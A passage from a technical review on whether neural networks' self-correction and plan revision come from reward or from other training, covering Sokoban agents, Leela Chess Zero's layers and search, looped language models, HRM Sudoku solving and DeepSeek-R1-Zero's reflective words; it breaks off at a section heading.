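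The result raises the question of whether prediction also contributes to planning in the Sokoban agents. Their network is trained to estimate its future reward as well as choose moves, and both tasks shape the same hidden state. In Sokoban, that estimate depends largely on how many squares the agent still has to cross, so learning to make it may encourage the network to work out routes. Reward would still drive the learning, but partly through prediction and not only through the choice of better moves. Researchers could test this by preventing errors in the estimate from changing the shared part of the network.

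| Network and game | Repeats within a move | Memory between moves | Can probes read a plan? | Does the plan improve with more computation? | Do edits change the moves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3), Sokoban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DRC(1,9), Sokoban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DRC(9,1), Sokoban | No | Yes | Yes, in later layers | Yes | Yes |
| DRC(1,1), Sokoban | No | Yes | Yes, mainly short-term | Yes | Not reported |
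| ResNet, Sokoban | No | No | Yes | From layer to layer | Yes |
| DRC(3,3), Mini PacMan | Yes | Yes | Partly | In selected examples | Not reported |
| Recurrent agent, ForageWorld | No | Yes | Future position, with an added target | Not reported | Not reported |

### The same network without reward

All these comparisons change the network or the game but still use reinforcement learning. To find out what reward contributes, researchers would have to train the same DRC on the same levels to imitate an expert's moves, without any reward.

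Guez and colleagues ran part of this experiment when they trained the DRC(3,3) and the DRC(1,1) to copy an expert policy and measured how well each predicted the expert's moves on new levels. The larger network generalised better, as it did when it learned from reward. They used this result to study overfitting and did not report testing the imitators with extra thinking time, so their results don't show whether those networks could improve a plan.

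Plan revision might also appear in a network trained by imitation. Such a network must also pick the right first push on a board full of dead ends, and a mechanism that prunes blocked routes would help it do so. Gradients would reach that mechanism through the hidden state, as they do in reinforcement learning. However, the network trains only on positions that the expert reached, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes during training. If the expert plays perfectly, the training data also contains no examples of taking extra time.

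A fuller test is possible because Taufeeque and colleagues have published their trained networks and a set of optimal solutions to Sokoban levels, found by the A* search algorithm. These solutions contain no cycles for a network to copy. Researchers could train a DRC on them and repeat the original network's tests, using thinking steps and the sign reversal that stopped the original from backtracking. If the new network passed, the need to choose good moves would be enough to explain the revisions, whether that need came from reward or from examples. If it predicted the expert's moves well but did not improve with extra time, that would be much better evidence for the role of reward than any of the training curves.

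## What chess engines revise, and what their networks learn

A chess engine's search changes its preferred move because programmers wrote it to do so. Evidence that training produces revision would have to come from inside the network, where the preferred move may differ from one layer to the next.

### How the search drops a move

The engine uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one visit at a time. On each visit, the engine follows moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not evaluated. The network scores that position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The engine then passes the score back to every move on the path, reversing the sign at each turn. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* lists the numbers the engine stores for each move: the number of visits $N$, the average evaluation $Q$ of the positions explored after it,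 and the prior $P$, which is the probability the network gave the move before any search.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the rule for choosing where to go next. At every position, the program follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum N}}{1+N}$$

where the sum counts the visits to all the moves available there and $c$ sets how much the prior matters. The second term is large for moves with a high prior and few visits. When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

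Suppose the network gives a pawn capture a prior of 0.8 and a quiet retreat a prior of 0.2. Let $c$ be 1, and let an unvisited move have a $Q$ of 0. The first four visits to the capture return 0.5. On the fifth, the search finds a reply that traps the queen, so that visit and all later ones return −0.9. The retreat always returns 0.3.

| Total visits | Capture: $N$ | Capture: $Q$ | Retreat: $N$ | Retreat: $Q$ | Move the engine would play |
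|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0 | – | Capture |
| 6 | 6 | 0.03 | 0 | – | Capture |
| 11 | 6 | 0.03 | 5 | 0.30 | Capture |
| 15 | 7 | −0.10 | 8 | 0.30 | Retreat |
| 20 | 7 | −0.10 | 13 | 0.30 | Retreat |

Before the seventh visit, the capture scores $0.03 + 0.8 \times \sqrt{6}/7 = 0.31$ and the retreat scores $0.2 \times \sqrt{6} = 0.49$, so the search tries the retreat for the first time. The capture gets only one of the next 14 visits. This is backtracking, since the program returns to the starting position and tries a different move.

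The retreat has the better average from the seventh visit, but the engine would not play it until the fifteenth. Averaging makes the search slow to react to a single strong reply, and if that reply has a low prior, the search may take a long time to find it. According to Leela Chess Zero's documentation, the engine misses fairly shallow tactics for a program of its strength.

Training does not change the rule for switching moves. The program would still follow it if the priors and evaluations were random numbers, but the switches would rarely improve its play.

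### When switching helps

For chess positions with up to seven pieces, databases of perfect play show whether a switch corrected a mistake. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, used them to test Leela on about 20.7 million endgame positions with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it threw away a win or turned a draw into a loss. They tested a strong network and one that had received only 60 updates from a random start. The totals below add up their results for nine kinds of endgame.

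| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 visits | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 60 updates | 2,062,448 (10.0%) | 171,949 (0.8%) | 92% |
| Strong | 47,586 (0.2%) | 714 (0.003%) | 98% |

The search removed most of the mistakes even when the network had barely begun to train. Some of that benefit probably needs no training, because the program recognises checkmates and drawn positions by rule. But the weaker network with search still made more mistakes than the stronger network without it.

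The network's evaluations determine whether a switch improves the choice of move. In one position from Haque and colleagues, moving the queen to g1 wins and moving it to a1 only draws. The network gave the drawing move a slightly higher prior (0.107 against 0.097), but it evaluated the position at 0.35 after the winning move and 0.01 after the drawing move. The search switched to the winning move after a few visits.

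In another position, the search replaced a winning pawn push with a king move that only draws. The push was the network's first choice, but the network evaluated the position after the king move slightly higher (0.146 against 0.105). With up to 1,600 visits, the engine played the king move. It went back to the push only after about 2,700 visits, when the tree was deep enough to confirm the win. Game results train the evaluations, so reward affects how good an engine's revisions are, but it isn't the reason the engine revises.

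### What the network learns from the search

As in AlphaZero, training fits Leela's value output to the results of self-play games and its policy output to the search's visits. In the example above, the network gave the capture 80% and the retreat 20%, while the search gave them 35% and 65% of its visits. With $\pi_a$ for the share of visits to move $a$ and $p_a$ for the network's probability, the policy loss is the cross-entropy $-\sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$. This loss starts at 1.12 and would reach its minimum of 0.65 if the network matched the search exactly. Training pushes each move's logit by an amount proportional to $\pi_a - p_a$, which is $+0.45$ for the retreat.

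This avoids much of the difficulty that a plain policy gradient has with rare actions. A plain policy gradient pushes a move with a probability of one in a million by only about a millionth of the move's advantage. With search visits as the target, the push is 0.65 if the search gives that move 65% of its visits. The search still has to find the move first, which a tiny prior makes unlikely. Leela's training games therefore add random noise to the priors at the starting position of each search. They also treat unvisited moves from that position as certain wins, so in practice the search tries every one of them at least once.

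However, the target contains only moves, not the order in which the search considered them or any instruction to favor one move and then switch to another. If changing the leading move between layers makes the final prediction more accurate, gradient descent can gradually produce this change, as it can in any network trained to predict something. The target may even discourage revision, since it rewards a network for giving the search's final choice immediately.

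The training loop as a whole is reinforcement learning, but the policy output learns by imitating a stronger player, which is the same network combined with a search. Reward affects the policy output only indirectly.

The network that researchers have studied most has an even looser connection to reward. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) note in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that this network, T82, learned by supervised training on an earlier model's searches. Leela Chess Zero still offers T82 for download but now uses a newer network in competitions. Haque and colleagues report that the Leela networks trained on other networks' game records were stronger than those trained by self-play. A network can therefore become very strong by imitation, as long as reward has shaped the player it imitates.

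### Looking ahead in one pass

T82 has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. It can choose a move without search by passing the position through its layers once. Jenner and colleagues tested whether it considers future moves during that single pass.

The experiments used 22,500 puzzles that T82 solved and a weaker network did not. Each puzzle has one winning first move and a known best continuation. Chess researchers count both players' moves, so the third move is the first player's next move after the opponent's reply.

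To find out which squares hold important information, the researchers slightly altered each position, for example by adding a piece, in a way that strongly affected T82 but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into T82's pass over the original. At layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Doing it to whichever of the 61 unrelated squares mattered most in each puzzle reduced them by only 0.55 on average.

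Attention heads are the parts of the network that carry information between squares. In one head in layer 12, the researchers cut the connection from the third move's landing square to the first move's. This meant setting to zero just one of about 1.5 million numbers in the network's attention patterns. In more than 10% of puzzles, the cut reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

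A probe could also predict the third move's landing square from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Together, the three results are good evidence that the network uses a future move to choose the current one.

A network could look ahead without revising, by following one good line from the start. Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. They also chose difficult positions in which looking ahead should matter, so their results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games.

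*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. The probe became less accurate with distance, and its accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still higher than for an untrained network. The head in layer 12 also seems to carry information back from these later moves, and it matters most when the line leads to checkmate.

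Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square for the third move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. The network therefore seems to represent both lines and weigh them against each other, much as the Sokoban agent does with routes. Cruz could not determine whether this is real planning or sophisticated pattern matching. Two lines can also compete without the network first settling on one and then giving it up.

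### Reading the move at every layer

Sandmann and colleagues looked more directly for changes in the network's choice of move. They switched off all the layers after a given point, kept the rescaling steps between layers, and fed the result into the normal policy output. This gave a full set of move probabilities at each depth, showing what the network would play if it stopped there.

These early readings produce playable but weak chess. In a tournament between them, the reading after layer 5 had a rating of 993 on the Elo scale used for chess players, compared with 1082 after layer 10, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the complete network. The ranking of moves had almost nothing in common with the final ranking until the last few layers, although the probabilities were about equally spread out throughout. The network therefore reorders the moves from layer to layer rather than gradually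 concentrating probability on one.

Two of the published puzzles show very different results. The first requires a knight sacrifice and the second a queen sacrifice, and both lead to checkmate on the player's next move.

| Reading after | Knight puzzle: right move | Knight puzzle: leading move | Queen puzzle: right move | Queen puzzle: leading move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 26.7% | Right move | 47.9% | Right move |
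| Layer 9 | 19.0% | A losing queen check (49.0%) | 56.1% | Right move |
| Layer 11 | 39.1% | Right move | 60.3% | Right move |
| Layer 12 | 28.0% | A rook move (51.7%) | 88.3% | Right move |
| Layer 13 | 49.2% | Right move | 30.6% | Right move |
| Final output | 87.5% | Right move | 5.8% | A queen retreat (37.0%) |

In the knight puzzle, the network switches back and forth between moves and ends on the winning one. In the queen puzzle, the winning move ranks first after every layer except the last, which replaces it with a losing retreat.

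Training never required the middle layers to produce a move, so an early lead of 27% is weak evidence of commitment to a move. The 88% in the queen puzzle is much stronger evidence.

### Right answers that the last layers lose

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the right move ranked first at some layer but not in the final output. Using filters similar to Jenner and colleagues', they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave the player's later winning moves a probability above 50% once the right first move had been played. This makes it unlikely that the early layers found the right move by luck.

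The filters select puzzles that a weaker network fails, so forgetting is less common among ordinary puzzles. The researchers' other figures imply that the network forgets about 450 of 10,000 ordinary puzzles and solves about 8,860. They also found forgotten puzzles in Leela networks of other sizes, but tested the causes in only one network.

Looking ahead clearly contributes to the right answers that the network later drops, so a failure to look ahead probably doesn't explain why it drops them. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. The third move's landing square was again unusually important, and the probe reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. They also took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which the network showed signs of looking ahead and the right move still led after layer 13. Cutting the single connection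 in layer 12 removed the right move from the lead in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections. The researchers say that looking ahead works normally in these puzzles, which is mostly right, although its measured effects were somewhat smaller.

The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network instead plays a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. The network usually drops the winning move late, as 63.4% of these puzzles are still solved just before the final step of the last layer.

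In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output gives the player a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move its policy output chose. These estimates come from playing each move and running the network again on the new position, which is not part of the policy's input when it chooses a move. The average estimated winning chance is 21.6% before the right move and 75.6% after it, so the result doesn't mean that the network detects the win in the original position and ignores it.

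### Testing the preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe moves. To measure this, they used hand-written scoring terms from an old version of the chess engine Stockfish, such as king safety and each side's threats. They calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change each score on average. The later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

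They then tested whether this preference causes the forgetting. For each scoring term, they found the direction $v$ in the network's activations that most increased the final preference for it, and moved the activations along that direction on every square:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,v$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average size of the activations at that layer and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. A negative $\alpha$ weakens the preference. The best setting, $\alpha = -0.5$ at layer 13, weakened the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which the researchers had used to choose the setting.

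On the 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same edit led to 519 new solutions and 129 new failures, raising the solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.5%. Random edits of the same kind helped much less, so the direction of the edit matters.

The result supports the explanation but doesn't fully establish it. With the edit, the network also solved 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles that it had not solved at any layer, so there was no earlier right answer to restore. The edit seems to make the network play more boldly overall, which helps on puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their scoring terms merely picked out captures, checks and sacrifices, and found that this accounted for only part of the effect. They measured the effect on puzzles rather than in games, where bolder play might lose more than it gains.

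### A revision can help on average and still be wrong

The researchers' figures suggest that the network does better with its last layer than without it, despite the forgotten puzzles. Across the 32,249 forgotten and solved puzzles, the network ranks the right first move highest after layer 13 in about 21,900. The last layer turns about 3,800 of these (17%) into wrong answers, but it also corrects about 5,500 wrong ones. It raises the network's tournament rating by almost 600 points.

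The last layer therefore passes the test of benefit, but it is less certain whether it responds to errors. It seems to react to the kind of move that is leading, and to rank risky moves lower whether or not they work. Because most sacrifices in ordinary games are bad, this can correct many mistakes without detecting that any particular move is a mistake.

Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on every forgotten puzzle, and on average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move, so the training target did not cause the wrong revisions. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have had to learn the sacrifice. They probably never came up, and a general preference for safety fits the positions that did.

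This limits what training can be expected to produce. Training favours a revision that improves the average result over the training positions, so it can keep one that makes many right answers wrong, as long as it corrects a greater number of wrong ones.

### What the outer search can repair

In normal use, the engine searches before it moves, so the network alone doesn't determine the move. Sandmann and colleagues varied the engine's search budget and counted how often it played the right first move. They also tested a version that took its priors from layer 13, which skipped the last layer's changes.

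| Positions evaluated | Forgotten puzzles, normal network | Forgotten puzzles, priors from layer 13 | Solved puzzles, normal network | Solved puzzles, priors from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0% | 43.7% | 100% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | over 99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100% | 99.97% |
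| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 99.99% |

With only eight evaluations, the search fixes more than half of the forgotten puzzles and gets about five of the 23,601 solved ones wrong. This is a far better record than the last layer's, and it comes from the part of the engine that programmers wrote. The comparison slightly favors the search because it leaves out the puzzles that the network failed at every layer.

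The last layer lowers the prior of the right move, so the search takes longer to explore that move and correct the error. On solved puzzles, the last layer's advantage almost disappears after eight evaluations.

The search can make these repairs because it plays the neglected move and evaluates the resulting position, where the win is usually much easier to see. The search fails when that evaluation is wrong too. In 49 of the forgotten puzzles, even the training search did not favour the right move. In most of these, the value output rated the position after the right move as losing, so the search soon stopped exploring that move.

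Sandmann and colleagues point out that language models trained with reward have no equivalent safeguard. During training, no separate program tries steps to which the model assigns low probability and returns the results, so the model finds a correct line of reasoning only as often as it already tends to write one.

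## Self-correction in models trained without reward

Some networks trained without reward also revise their answers. They learned by predicting text or copying correct solutions, so reward is at most one route to self-correction. Most of the clearest cases are networks that, like the Sokoban agent, run the same layers several times before answering.

### A language model that revises before it writes

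Cui and Ye studied Huginn-0125, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next token. Two layers first process the text, a block of four layers then runs repeatedly, and two final layers turn the result into probabilities. The number of passes through the block varied at random during training, so the final layers had to make a usable prediction after any number of passes. Researchers can therefore read off the answer the model would give if stopped after each pass. *Multimodal Latent Reasoning via Hierarchical Visual Cues Injection* (2026) adds that gradients ran back through only the last eight passes during training.

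Cui and Ye wrote 260 questions with four options each. Some tested facts, definitions, logic or arithmetic, and others were deliberately misleading. They ran the model for 30 passes on each question, with the options in 25 different orders. They counted the model as backtracking when the abandoned answer and the final one each led for at least three passes in a row, which happened in 32% of cases. When asked how biologists classify starfish, for example, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

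The model also settled sooner on easier questions. Cui and Ye counted the passes until the model's probabilities had almost stopped changing. Questions took 54% more passes with plausible wrong options than with obviously unrelated ones. The easy versions therefore took about 35% fewer passes, although the paper's abstract gives the reduction as 54%. When none of the options was right, the probabilities stayed spread out for all 30 passes.

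Huginn's training text may have included people correcting themselves, but the model can't have copied these reversals directly, because text contains no examples of what a network should do between one hidden pass and the next. Training with a random number of passes may have encouraged the reversals, since a model that might have to answer early does better with a quick guess that it can replace later.

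### Do Huginn's reversals correct errors?

Cui and Ye conclude that the model is more accurate because it revises, but the 34% advantage they report is only a correlation. Reversals ended on the right answer 52% of the time, so if the advantage is relative, the other cases were right about 39% of the time. (An advantage of 34 percentage points would put them at 18%, which is worse than guessing.) The other cases include those where the model stayed with a tempting wrong answer or never settled on one, so their lower accuracy doesn't show that reversing helps.

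Cui and Ye's 52% is also less impressive than it looks, because a model could match it without detecting any error. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model ignored its first answer and chose again, with a 39% chance of picking the right option and a 25% chance of repeating the same wrong one. When its answer changed, it would be right in $0.39/0.75 = 52\%$ of cases.

Cui and Ye's other main result is that in 72% of reversals, the answer the model abandoned was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. They compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but their breakdown covers only the three wrong options, so the chance rate should be about a third. The observed rate is still more than twice that, but this may only mean that the model tends to start with the closest option. To show that the model is especially likely to reject it, Cui and Ye would also need to report how often the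 model starts with that option and keeps it.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, found little sign of step-by-step reasoning in the same model. On problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, they expected the intermediate result, 6, to become prominent before the answer, 7. In 67 problems that the model got right, both numbers rose quickly in prominence in the early passes. The two numbers often swapped places around the sixth pass. Lu and colleagues suggest this could be a re-evaluation, but they did not investigate it.

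Lu and colleagues also found that readings of the hidden state depend heavily on the layer and the decoding method. This doesn't undermine Cui and Ye's readings, which used the end of each pass and the model's own final layers. That combination also gave sensible results in the arithmetic tests. The more serious problem is that the extra passes helped little. On school mathematics without written reasoning, accuracy rose only from 3.1% with four passes to 4.9% with 32, then stopped improving. With written reasoning, the model scored between 25% and 38%, depending on how strictly the researchers graded the format.

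### Solving a maze without changing course

Earlier work had shown that networks trained on correct solutions could use extra passes to solve harder problems. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) trained a recurrent network on 9-by-9 mazes, using at most 30 passes. With more passes, it solved 97% of 59-by-59 mazes. With about 2,000, it solved 74% of 201-by-201 mazes.

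The network could also recover from errors the researchers introduced. They ran it on one maze for 50 passes, then replaced its hidden state with the state from a different maze. It returned to a solution for the original maze, which it was still receiving as input. It also recovered when they set its hidden state to zero. Versions that received the maze only at the start could not do this.

The network's recovery from an error it didn't make doesn't show that it makes and corrects its own errors, and later work suggests that it seldom needs to. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) compared the network's output with that of dead-end filling, which repeatedly blocks off squares with only one exit until only the path remains. Their outputs matched on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes. In mazes with loops, both left the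 loops in the answer, and running the network for more than 30 passes did not help. Dead-end filling eliminates squares that cannot be on the path and never chooses a route and then abandons it, so the network can benefit from more time without revising anything.

The network doesn't exactly match dead-end filling. If the starting square has more than one exit, dead-end filling still works, but the network's accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes falls from 100% to 72%. Knutson and colleagues also found that the network's hidden state usually ends up alternating between two points, even when the output is correct and no longer changes. A changing hidden state is therefore not enough to show revision, and researchers also have to check whether the answer changes.

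### A Sudoku network that escapes a wrong answer

Stronger evidence of revision comes from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million parameters that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating a hidden state. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) reports, based on pictures of the network's intermediate answers, that on Sudoku the network appears to explore solutions and "backtracks when it hits dead ends".

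*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) followed the hidden state more closely. On some puzzles, the hidden state soon reached a wrong solution and stayed near it for many rounds of computation, then suddenly moved to the right one. On others, it never left the wrong one. In one example, Ren and Liu started the hidden state at many points around both solutions, and it moved towards whichever was closer. When it started near the wrong one, it took a long and variable time to leave, if it left at all.

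These cases show commitment more clearly than three passes in the lead, and the puzzle provides no new information that could explain the change. The wrong solution in the example broke some of Sudoku's rules, so the network could in principle have detected the error. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained probes that identified rule violations from HRM's hidden state with about 88% accuracy. But removing the directions the probes used did no more harm than removing random ones. There is no evidence yet that the network uses this information in this form to reject a bad solution.

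Ren and Liu describe the process as guessing, because most rounds make no progress and success depends heavily on where the network starts. They gave the network several versions of each puzzle with the digits relabelled and took a majority vote among the runs that finished. This raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%, so many of the failures came from an unlucky start rather than an inability to solve the puzzle.

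A small component of HRM uses reinforcement learning to learn when to stop. The network learns to produce answers through supervised training, which compares its output with the correct solution after every round.

### Copying a search program's mistakes

A more direct way to teach revision without reward is to provide examples of it. Qin and colleagues trained models from random weights on Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. The examples came from a search program that tried combinations and went back to an earlier point whenever it reached a dead end. The program solved 57% of 500,000 puzzles. One model learned to reproduce the program's full records, including the dead ends, while another learned only the successful steps from the puzzles the program had solved. They also trained a similar pair on Sudoku.

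At equal compute, the backtracking model did better on Sudoku, but the model trained on direct solutions did better on Countdown. Qin and colleagues think the depth of the search explains the difference. A Countdown solution takes three operations, while a hard Sudoku puzzle has 50 to 60 cells to fill. To test this explanation, they joined two Countdown puzzles, which narrowed the direct model's lead and sometimes reversed it. Filling in ten more Sudoku cells at the start narrowed the backtracking model's lead at the larger of two model sizes, but the result was unclear at the smaller one.

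The Countdown records also contained more backtracking than the model needed to write. The standard backtracking model solved 102 of 200 test puzzles, while a model trained on records that left out the last step of each search path solved 124. Increasing the size of the standard model did not help, because it already performed about as well as the program it was copying.

Qin and colleagues then continued training both Countdown models with reinforcement learning on the same puzzles:

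- **The backtracking model** improved from 51% to nearly 70%, well above the program's 57%. Its pattern of mistakes also became less like the program's, which suggests that it had learned a different way to search.
- **The direct model** learned to solve 82 of the 200 test puzzles on its first attempt. It had already been able to solve all 82 within 64 attempts. Its attempts became less varied, so it gained little from making more of them.

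Reward therefore improved backtracking in a model that had already learned it by imitation. The direct model's training data contained no written dead ends, so it would have backtracked extremely rarely, and reward had little opportunity to reinforce the behavior.

### Repetition, data and the loss

Several of these studies changed one part of the training or design and kept the rest broadly the same.

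| Change | Kept the same | Puzzles solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 rounds of computation instead of one | Sudoku data and approximate model size | Under 1% → 48–51% | Rodrigues and Kang |
| Partly solved puzzles added to the training data | HRM's design and loss | 55.0% → 59.9% | Ren and Liu |
| Training to continue from partial solutions | Maze data and a network that sees the maze on every pass | 83% → 97% | Bansal and colleagues |
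| Reward added after imitation | Countdown puzzles and a model that already backtracks | 51% → nearly 70% | Qin and colleagues |

The first comparison shows the largest effect, but the repeating networks did about 16 times as much computation. A fairer comparison would include a network with as many separate layers as the others had repeated ones. Repetition also doesn't guarantee improvement. *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that these models tend to make a large update on the first pass and then drift in later ones.

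Training data affects whether a network keeps a correct answer once it finds one. The original HRM had trained only on very hard puzzles. When Ren and Liu gave it puzzles with a single row or cell missing, it often found the solution and then changed it to a wrong answer, and it stayed stable only about 75% of the time. Adding partly solved puzzles to its training data eliminated this problem, reducing the break rate on easy puzzles without any change to the network's design.

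The loss can teach a network to recover from its own unfinished work. Bansal and colleagues ran their network for a random number of passes $n$, then trained it to reach the solution after a further $k$ passes, starting from whatever state it was in. They combined this with the ordinary loss for a full run:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{full run}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{continue}}$$

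For mazes, $\alpha$ was only 0.01, but adding the second term still produced the improvement shown in the table. In a preliminary experiment with a loss designed to penalise slow solutions, the network solved 93.8% of 33-by-33 mazes but none of the 59-by-59 ones.

A supervised loss also avoids the difficulty of training rare actions with reward, much as the search's move choices do in chess training. If the network gives the right answer a probability $p$, the loss pushes up that answer's logit in proportion to $1-p$, which is almost 1 for a very rare answer. The loss can therefore shape the hidden computation even if the network almost never produces the right answer. However, supervised training requires the right answer to every training problem, while reward requires only a way to score the network's attempts.

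HRM is good evidence that a network can learn to replace a wrong answer without any reward for the answer itself. Its training penalised wrong answers, and its design gave it time to change them. Self-correction may therefore arise from any training that favours a better final answer, not just reinforcement learning. This makes it more likely that a Sokoban network trained only on optimal solutions would also learn to drop blocked routes.

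## Whether base models already corrected themselves

DeepSeek claimed in January 2025 that its language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero had learned from reward alone to re-examine its reasoning, and *Nature* published a revised version of the report that September. How much reward contributed depends on what the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, could already do.

### What DeepSeek reported

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers skipped fine-tuning because they suspected that human-written solutions, which often leave out reflection and checking, would for this and other reasons limit what the model could discover. They prompted the model to give a reasoning process and then an answer, without mentioning reconsidering anything. During training, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

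The "aha moment" occurred while an intermediate version of the model was solving the equation $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$. The model squared both sides, rearranged the result and later wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returned to the original equation and squared both sides again. The published excerpt is weak evidence of self-correction, even though this looks like backtracking. The algebra before the interruption is correct as printed, the excerpt omits the lines between that algebra and the interruption, and it ends before the model reaches an answer.

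The report's supplement gives broader evidence by tracking ten words that three experts chose as associated with reflection: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". These words became five to seven times as common over the course of training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose in sharp spikes after step 8,000.

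Longer responses probably account for much of the overall increase in reflective words. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared R1-Zero with its base model on 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Average length grew about eightfold, from 621 to 4,965 characters for correct responses and from 1,039 to 8,206 for incorrect ones. If DeepSeek counted words per response, reflective words may not have become any more common per page. The comparison is rough, since the two teams may have used different questions. The list of reflective words also includes "but" and "however", which have many other uses.

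A change in the training set-up might explain why "wait" rose from almost nothing, which length can't explain. At step 8,200 the developers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and length jumped. Before the change, if the model reached the limit while reconsidering its answer, it could not earn the reward for a correct one. Afterwards, some of these attempts could finish, so reconsidering would have been rewarded more often. Only a second run with a constant limit could confirm this explanation.

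The supplement also contains evidence for inheritance. A fivefold increase means the model already used some of the words at the start. Its pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek accepts that the base model had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". Some web pages in the data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek did not add them on purpose. The report concludes that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, which hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation can bring out. This conclusion is closer to the inherited-priors explanation than the report's remarks about "the right incentives" suggest.

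### Reflection before any reward

Liu and colleagues looked for self-reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base, using the MATH questions and R1-Zero's prompt. They sampled eight responses to each question and ran two detectors. One searched for 15 terms such as "recheck", "think again" and "go over the steps", leaving out "wait" because that word caused too many false alarms. The other used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether each response showed self-reflection. Combining the two, they found "a decent amount" of self-reflection in the base model, and more in R1-Zero.

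In one response to a question about Pascal's triangle, the base model breaks off a calculation with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." It then gives a correct formula for the number of entries in the first $n$ rows. In another response, it finds that an equation has no valid solution and decides to recheck the problem's conditions. A third contains "Aha!", but there the model has only found a useful identity. The Pascal's triangle response looks like a real change of approach by a model that had no reinforcement learning.

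The overall count is harder to interpret. A question counted as showing reflection if at least one of its eight responses did, so if each response had a 5% chance, about 34% of questions would count. Both detectors also made mistakes. The phrase search flagged a response that used "check again" to mean trying the next number in a list. GPT-4o-mini flagged one that rejected 496 because it was not a multiple of 3 and moved on to 492. Requiring the detectors to agree removes many such errors, but it also misses reflection that uses phrases not on the list. "Re-evaluate" is common in the Qwen2.5 models and absent from the DeepSeek ones, while Llama models often use "think again". A fixed phrase list can therefore make one model family look more reflective than another because of its wording.

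Even a low rate of revision in the base model would have produced enough examples for reward to reinforce. If only 1% of the base model's responses contained a revision, about 53,000 of R1-Zero's 5.3 million training attempts would have contained one at that starting rate.

Liu and colleagues also found a reason why responses might grow longer without any benefit. As usually implemented, GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length. A wrong answer with a score of −0.58 is then penalised by 0.00058 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, but by only 0.000145 if it is 4,000 tokens long, so training favours long wrong answers over short ones. When they trained a small Qwen model this way, its responses kept growing even as the reward improved more slowly. Removing the divisions by length and by standard deviation largely stopped this growth. DeepSeek's report gives a formula without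 the division by length, so it is unclear whether the bias affected R1-Zero.

### Recovering from planted errors

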